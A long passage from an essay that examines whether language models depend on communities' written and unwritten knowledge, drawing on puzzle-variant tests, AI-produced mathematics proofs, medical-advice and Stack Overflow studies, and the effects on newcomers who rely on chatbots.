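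Votes don't help much here, because members vote for a good joke as readily as for good advice. A filter that discards low-scoring comments may therefore keep the joke and remove a dull but correct reply. Google responded to the glue episode partly by limiting the use of forum posts and similar material where they might lead to misleading advice. This can keep jokes out of answers even when the system can't recognise them, but it also excludes sound advice from the same people.

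## Whether better models close the gap

Once people had explained the Glorbo hoax in print, any model trained on the explanations could recognise it. Collins and Thorne think much of the apparent progress of language models happens this way. People discuss a question until they agree on an answer, and later models learn it from the written record, or developers add it "by hand". Their opponents hold that the models themselves have become more capable and can now answer questions nobody has discussed.

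Collins and Thorne accept that scale, architecture and training methods improve models, and say only that sudden gains on particular kinds of question can also come from the growing record. This is hard to dispute. They make a bolder claim in their conclusion, where they write that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. They tested this prediction with a puzzle about a game show.

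### Glass doors and goats after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to B. The contestant should switch. Door A had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and still does, because the host can always find a goat to reveal. That leaves a 2/3 chance for B.

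In a 2023 Medium post, Colin Fraser described giving ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. The contestant can see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that either the model had learned from online discussion of the glass doors or developers had inserted the answer.

Collins and Thorne have no direct evidence of either, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although it is unlikely that anyone had written about it before. The model may have learned from the glass doors that a clue can reveal the car's position. But if it can apply that idea to a new clue, it doesn't need people to discuss every variant first. They say how it managed this "remains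 a puzzle".

In April 2025 they tried their own version of the Monty Hall problem. The few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, the contestant picks box A, and the host shows that box C contains a goat. They asked 20 models from ten companies whether the contestant should change boxes, and all 20 answered that the contestant should switch to B. The models that mentioned the apocalypse treated it as background detail or wrote that the logic still applied.

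Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and kept ten. All ten said that a survivor might prefer a goat, for example for its milk or meat. Someone who wants a goat should not switch from box A to box B, since A contains a goat with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Box C is better still because its goat is in plain view. One respondent chose box C.

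The four discarded replies make little difference. Two gave no explanation and two disputed the standard solution. Even if all four count as missing the point, ten of 14 people considered the goat's new value and none of the 20 models did. A bigger problem is that the people had just heard the standard solution, while the models received only the question. When the people heard the puzzle again with an apocalypse in it, they could guess that the apocalypse was there for a reason.

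The question is also ambiguous, because it doesn't say what the contestant wants. A reader who takes it as a puzzle about winning the car should answer "switch". One of the ten respondents pointed out that the original logic holds if the survivors still want the car, and two others got the odds wrong. In the apocalypse version, the models answered one reading correctly and overlooked the other, which is a lesser fault than ChatGPT's mistaken answer about the glass doors. Newer models have also long since replaced those on the panel, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

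### Why a retest would settle little

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the apocalypse question differently within a year or two if their paper was published and discussed. They published the paper in the journal *Synthese* in April 2026, and nobody seems to have reported a retest since.

If a current model did mention the value of the goat, it might have learned the answer from the paper, or it might be a better model. A pass is about equally likely under both explanations, so it would not be evidence for one over the other.

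Newer models might do better because they are more capable or because they have seen more published discussion of the questions. To find out which, researchers could write several dozen new questions, keep them private, and put them to older and newer models with web search switched off. If only the published discussion matters, the newer models should do no better than the older ones. Researchers could also show an older model the published discussion of the apocalypse question. If it then passed that question but still failed the private ones, the discussion would explain that one success but not a general improvement.

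Something like this happened by chance with a question that spread online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on four assistants. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The post then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, so later models could learn the answer from people, as ChatGPT may have done with the glass doors.

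At least one model got the question right without training on discussion of it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B favoured driving in all six. Its training data ended in June 2024, well before the question spread.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 new questions that hide an impossibility among distracting numbers. One type involves a tool that can't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had discussed these questions before, so the gains suggest that the models themselves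 had improved, although developers may have trained the newer ones on similar traps. The scores also exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that a strong model had already answered incorrectly.

### When there is too much text

Collins and Thorne describe a second kind of failure, overshadowing, in which a model gives the familiar answer to a famous question even though the question has changed. One of their examples, from the writer Nikhil Anand, is based on Schrödinger's cat. In the usual version of the thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive atom whose decay would kill it, and the cat has an even chance of being alive when the box is opened. When Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later, GPT-4o replied "50%".

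Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured the effect with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

| Who answered | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
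| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorised, but less likely to solve altered versions of them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 famous logic puzzles and found the same weakness. The models often repeated memorised solutions that no longer fitted.

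Overshadowing complicates the claim about the growing record, because more text about a familiar puzzle makes a new question harder for models to answer. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that overshadowing could also explain their apocalypse result. If so, the models failed because people had written so much about the original puzzle, and the lack of any discussion of hungry survivors may have mattered less.

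The drop in performance on the altered riddles varied a good deal between models. It was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without their extended reasoning modes, which may have made the problem look worse. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) supports this suspicion. It compared classic probability puzzles with disguised versions, including a Monty Hall variant in which the contestant should not switch. Scores were more than 20% lower on average on the disguised versions, and models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did worst.

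The prompt can matter more than the model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials when a short prompt told it how to structure its reasoning. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The model and its training data were the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference.

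These failures have little to do with tacit knowledge. Everyone knows that a car has to be at the car wash, and models have that information too. Wu and colleagues found that models that had gone along with an impossible task could often state the relevant fact when asked without the distracting details. *BrainBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about questions of this type, on which models averaged 40%. These failures are another example of a knowing-doing gap, and are weak evidence of what models lack when a community hasn't written something down.

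### Mathematics in 2026

The written record can't already contain a proof of an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

One of the papers with Lean code proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof introduces a "completely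 new bizarre code", different from the "long code" and "short code" that specialists already had. A code here is a way of writing information so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols.

Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. A specialist would have anticipated colleagues' doubts and answered them. The proof did not read like the work of a member, but it was correct, unlike the reply about the g-pawn that had sounded like a regular.

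Other results contradicted what specialists believed. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (tables of numbers) takes roughly *n*^ω steps, and mathematicians had sought the lowest possible ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that it was 2. OpenAI's AI found a method with ω = 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better. A model that only repeated the community's opinion, whether written or spoken, would presumably have given 2 as the answer. A few days before the November result, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) had reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

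These proofs no doubt build on methods people had published, as human proofs do, and Collins and Thorne could say so in reply. People were also still making progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. But earlier models had access to most of the same literature and did not find these proofs, so the growth of the literature is a poor explanation for the improvement.

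### A proof that its community might have forgotten

The classification of finite simple groups is a more direct test of the role of unwritten knowledge. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling around 15,000 pages. Steingart (2012) argues in *A Group Theory of Group Theory* that their techniques spread mainly through personal contact, and that the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments they had already settled in person.

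The proof deserves its reputation for resting on unwritten understanding. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* quotes two reviewers who admitted they had not read long papers in full. Group theorists often relied on an author's reputation instead. As the specialists aged, they worried that nobody would be able to piece the proof together. One of them, Stephen Smith, said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

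*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean code. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the final proof uses a different argument.

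The agents and the staff who directed them evidently completed the proof without having belonged to the original community, but they had a good deal of help from it. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books and explain that the agents were given a blueprint to start from. Group theorists had also spent decades writing down what they feared losing, including at least eight volumes of a clearer "second-generation" proof. The case suggests that much of the group theorists' unwritten knowledge was relational, meaning they could write it down once they tried, and that agents could work out some of what was still missing.

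DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise* that such proofs do not add to mathematicians' shared knowledge until people have read, criticised and absorbed them. They compare OpenAI's release to industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention of the people who must do this. This fits Collins's premise that knowledge belongs to groups. They have a fair point about what mathematicians now understand, but it doesn't explain how a model without the community's unwritten knowledge could solve the community's hardest problems.

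### The exemption for hypernormal science

Collins and Thorne anticipated evidence of this kind, writing that any field in which computers make original contributions "must be close to being hypernormal". In a hypernormal science, researchers agree so fully on methods that progress needs neither creativity nor persuasion. They still rely on tacit knowledge, but much of what they do imitates a machine. Collins compares this to a salute, which is the same movement every time, unlike a greeting, which has to suit the occasion.

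Mathematics fits part of this description, since Lean can check a proof without anyone having to persuade a colleague. The rest of the description fits badly. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true, and the proof seems to have taken creativity, since it needed a construction that surprised a specialist who had spent years on the problem.

The exemption could also make the claim untestable. If a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine contributes to it, no contribution can be evidence against Collins and Thorne's claim. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) complains about critics who respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever denied it was possible, and then name another that would impress them. Collins and Thorne at least stated their exemption in advance, but they gave no way to tell which fields it covers before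 a machine succeeds.

One way to repair the claim would be to classify fields beforehand by whether a program can check an answer without consulting the field's members. Mathematics and chess would then be exempt. The claim would still predict that models do worse than specialists at judgements only members can settle, such as which papers to ignore or which measurements to trust.

A recent case from astrophysics fits this narrower claim. In November 2026 a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes what happened when the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them. One was in a study of how galaxies' chemical make-up relates to their mass. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but not an error. The model's correction gave too much weight to one calibration, a formula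 for estimating chemical make-up from a galaxy's light. Researchers in the field generally avoid relying on that calibration alone. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the study, since he had co-written a paper criticising its claim.

The sample is small. Astrophysicists have presumably written about the weakness of individual calibrations, so the model may have had the relevant papers but given them too little weight. Even so, a current model made a mistake that a specialist spotted quickly, in a field where no program could have corrected it.

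### How unwritten knowledge could reach models

Even if Collins is right that models depend on what people record, people can record more. Speech is the largest untapped source. Software can transcribe meetings and voice chat, so a group's conversations can enter the record without anyone writing them down. No group of specialists seems to have published an experiment in which a model learned from the group's private meetings, although this would be the most direct test of Collins's argument.

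Workplace logs already contain some expert judgement. For example, GPT-4o extracted advice from the tutoring conversations used by Cho and colleagues that was missing from the expert tutors' own account. A log shows what an expert did, but usually not the alternatives the expert rejected or a colleague's remark that changed the decision.

Developers can also pay people to supply what the record lacks. Mind Matters (2025), a website sceptical of AI, says that thousands of people now work on post-training to patch models' known mistakes. This is close to what Collins and Thorne mean by putting knowledge in by hand. The method works best for relational tacit knowledge, which an expert can write down once someone asks the right question. But developers who don't belong to the community may not know what to ask, and experts may leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

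A model that practices with feedback can discover things that no member of the community has told it. When Lean rejects a step in a proof, an agent can try another. Models also began to improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, where the game's rules provide the feedback. For such tasks, a model may not need the community's unwritten knowledge if it can reach the same result on its own.

Conventions are harder to learn through practice, because only members can tell a model that it has broken one. A forum could let a model post openly and learn from the votes and replies it received. That would come closer to socialisation than training on old threads, but the regulars would have to be willing to teach it.

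## How simulated answers mislead newcomers

Forum regulars can correct bad advice only if they see it. When a newcomer asks a chatbot instead of the forum, the regulars don't see the answer, and the newcomer is the person least able to spot a mistake in it.

### How a wrong answer gets through

Suppose the newcomer from the chess forum asks a chatbot about the early queen attack, and it recommends pushing the g-pawn at once. The newcomer doesn't know that the e5 pawn matters, and can judge only whether the answer is clear, confident and written in the right vocabulary. Collins and colleagues point out that people expect experts to be fluent and have few other reliable signs of expertise. Fluency used to be a fairly good sign, because people who talked like chess players had usually spent time with chess players, who would also have told them about the e5 pawn. Style can also mislead established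 members, such as the Finnish judges who mistook a model's slang for a human's.

On the forum, another regular could have pointed out that the queen can take the undefended pawn on e5. After a private chat, the newcomer can learn this only from the game, and if the opponent is also a beginner, they may miss the pawn and retreat the queen, so the advice will seem sound. Some bad advice even keeps people from discovering that it is wrong. A player who believed Google's false tip about *Trash Goblin* would chip carefully, break nothing and conclude that the care had worked. Bad advice about manners may be even harder to detect, since people don't always tell a newcomer who has annoyed them.

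The newcomer may then repeat the advice to another beginner on the forum. Regulars can correct the post if they see it. Otherwise the mistake stays in the written record, where it does the most harm if little else has been written about the game.

How often a model misleads readers depends partly on how many of its errors they catch. For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, an expert who catches 80% of the errors would be misled by 2, and a newcomer who catches 20% would be misled by 8. In general, if a model gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and the reader catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of answers that mislead the reader is *e*(1 − *c*).

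| Wrong answers out of 100 | Left after an expert's check | Left after a newcomer's check | Left if regulars then catch 80% of what the newcomer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Even if the model made half as many mistakes, it would mislead the newcomer twice as often as it now misleads the expert. In this example, showing the answers to regulars helps more than halving the mistakes would.

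Real newcomers may do better than this, because they mostly ask basic questions, which people have answered many times and models are more likely to get right. But people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one, so *c* could fall as models improve.

### Chatbots built on fringe physics

Collins and colleagues showed how fluent a wrong answer can be by building two chatbots on fringe papers, ten about gravitational waves and ten about the fine structure constant. The papers came from viXra, which hosts work outside the scientific mainstream, much of it by people who can write in the style of a physics paper. The chatbots used GPT-5.1, which had answered the researchers' basic questions well without these papers.

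On the six questions about gravitational waves, the two physicists gave the standard model an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the fringe chatbot 1.4. Most of the fringe chatbot's marks on the fine structure constant were zero.

Some wrong answers began correctly. When the researchers asked whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves, the fringe chatbot answered yes, but described the signals as waves in a field or in the vacuum rather than ripples in spacetime. Both physicists scored this answer 2. A newcomer who knew only that LIGO had detected something might have found the answer reassuring.

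Collins and colleagues report that the non-physicists among them could not have told the two sets of answers apart without help. But they tested no lay readers, so they can only infer that the public would be misled. They also see no reason to think anyone would come across such a chatbot at present. Collins's 2015 imitation game is better evidence, since outsiders in it could not tell experts from non-experts.

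### People asking for medical advice

The largest test of what ordinary people get from a chatbot comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned some to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest, the control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

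People who used a chatbot named at least one relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. VentureBeat, quoting the study before journal publication, gives 47.0% for the control group. This is consistent with the published paper, which reports that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. The two groups chose a course of action about equally well.

The chatbots did far better when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Comparing the stages shows where the knowledge was lost.

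| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

Part of the loss came from what participants left out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In one case reported by VentureBeat, a participant whose scenario described gallstones mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this. The participant didn't know which details a doctor would need, which is another case of mismatched saliences. Doctors ask questions to get the details that patients leave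 out.

The rest of the loss came after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful and held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions.

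The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, the chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so newer models may well ask better questions. The participants were acting out a scenario, without the pain or worry of a real illness. The study doesn't show that fluent mistakes were the main problem, because many participants failed to use correct advice. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

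Developers can't easily find such problems by having a model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it that it had no medical knowledge, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A model that knows which symptoms matter probably mentions them even when playing a newcomer, so it imitates one poorly.

### Programmers and their answers

Wrong answers from a language model can mislead even programmers, who can often check an answer by running the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. When 12 programmers compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time, even though they could tell which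 answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time.

The 52% figure is out of date, since ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, but the reasons the programmers gave are still of interest. Seven of the 12 said the explanations had seemed logical and insightful, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. All 12 had tried out code from at least one answer, but they often missed mistakes when checking took more work, such as reading long documentation.

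Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it. This counts against the assumption in the example above that experts catch far more errors, but the study had only 12 participants and could easily have missed even a large difference. A better test would give members and newcomers the same mix of right and wrong answers, all equally fluent, and compare how many errors each group caught.

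Some people also seem to pass on what a chatbot has told them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared activity on Stack Overflow in the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users who had mainly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more. Their answers became more similar to the ones GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, and the askers accepted a smaller share of them. Users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, but had a larger share accepted.

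This fits the idea that inexperienced people repeat a model's answers in public, and suggests that a community can still reject them. But the evidence is indirect. An answer can resemble GPT-3.5's without coming from it, and the person who accepts an answer may also be a newcomer. Many of the habitual askers were not new, because Kim, Vitale and colleagues included only those with at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT.

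They also describe an interview study of Wikipedia editors. Experienced editors used AI to start contributing on new topics, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines. Research on open-source software, which volunteers often write together in public, is more mixed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite work suggesting that heavy reliance on ChatGPT may harm less experienced programmers most, because its errors make code harder to debug. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot increased participation and the amount of code people contributed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of beginners at a game.

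### Novices who gained the most

In other settings, newcomers benefit most from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes field experiments at three large firms, where an AI coding assistant helped developers, especially less experienced ones, complete more tasks. The strongest evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. The company gradually gave some of them a tool that suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore.

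Agents solved about 15% more problems per hour with the tool. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not get significantly faster or slower and their quality fell slightly. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

The tool used GPT-3, which its developers had trained further on the company's own chats and records of their outcomes, giving more weight to chats by the best agents. The best agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, to avoid wasting time on the wrong problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft suggests that the tool spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge is probably relational, like the encouragement that GPT-4o found in the maths tutors' replies.

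The agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it failed, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed many of its suggestions but not among those who had usually ignored them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agents had solved the problem. Failures were also rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

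The agents' situation differed from that of the Oxford participants in several ways.

| | Support agents | Participants with a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned from | The company's own chats, with known outcomes | General text, with no record of similar conversations and their outcomes |
| What happened when it had little to go on | The tool made no suggestion | The chatbot usually answered anyway |
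| Who asked for the missing details | An agent whose job was to diagnose the problem | Often nobody |
| Whether the user saw the result | Usually, from the customer's next messages | No |
| Who else could correct a mistake | The customer, and a manager at weekly meetings | Nobody |

The model is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since GPT-3 was weaker than any of the three medical chatbots. The studies differ in several other ways at once, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. The company's managers also chose who received the tool first, although a small randomised trial gave similar results.

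A quick, pleasant reply may still leave the problem unsolved. In a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but found no drop in how often customers had to come back. Likewise, a forum chatbot trained only on replies that readers had liked could learn to recommend the g-pawn. Its developers would do better to use threads in which the newcomer returned to report what had happened, but few newcomers do.

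### Fewer questions in public

People who have already had an answer from a chatbot seldom post the question on a forum. Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, about 99% below its 2014 peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% lower than the pre-ChatGPT trend predicted.

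The kinds of question changed too. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes the 80% drop also applies to Python.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share in November 2025 | Estimated change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | −96% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | −87% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | −28% |

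Advanced questions therefore make up a larger share even though people probably ask fewer of them. Basic questions have nearly disappeared.

AI's role in these measured changes is an inference, but several findings support it. The decline was steeper for widely used languages, which had the most text for models to learn from. Han and colleagues found no similar change in the mix of topics between 2019 and 2022. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, and that newer users accounted for most of the decline.

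AI can't fully explain the decline in Stack Overflow questions, because The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also finds that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. According to Techzine, many users blame hostile moderators and a policy of focusing on a few "high-quality" questions, which puts off new users. The two explanations may reinforce each other, since a newcomer scolded by a moderator has one more reason to prefer a polite chatbot.

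A fall in public questions also doesn't prove that people share less knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that the figures would look the same if people had moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis. PPC Land adds that the question count leaves out people who only read the site, which still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Many of the basic questions that people no longer post probably already had answers there.

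The loss is easier to see for new subjects, which have no archive. Han and colleagues found that people still bring some of these subjects to the site, where the share of questions about using OpenAI's models in software rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. But as Kim, Vitale and colleagues point out, private conversations with a chatbot leave nothing for the next person to find. No other member checks these conversations, either. Regulars also stop seeing what confuses beginners, so they no longer write explanations for beginners.

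### Learning by doing the easy work

Beginners in many jobs learn on simple tasks while someone more experienced watches. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, worry that AI will take over these tasks. They rely on a model of skill by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, in which a novice nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing before the monitors register it. Nurses move from the first stage to the second by caring for many patients.

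Rousse and Scapini compare AI to an elevator that takes people straight to a higher floor. Someone who arrives that way can produce expert-looking work but may not be able to judge it. They argue that supervising AI requires that judgement, so a profession that lets AI do its beginners' work may run short of people who can supervise the AI.

Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they call the early economic data "somewhat cloudy". Han and colleagues report that the extra pay for knowing a particular programming language fell more for junior developers than for senior ones in 11 of 17 languages. This is weak support, because 17 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about one time in six.

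The customer-support study gives some reason for optimism. Fewer agents left the company once they had the tool, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring, and they acknowledge that firms might hire more novices or replace them with more powerful AI. They also found that the best agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If such agents stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from, though the researchers saw no sign of this during the study.

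Rousse and Scapini would keep apprenticeships and bring AI into them, with a human mentor helping the novice learn to judge its output. A chess club could easily do this. A beginner could ask a chatbot how to answer the early queen attack, then try the advice against a stronger player, who would take the pawn on e5.
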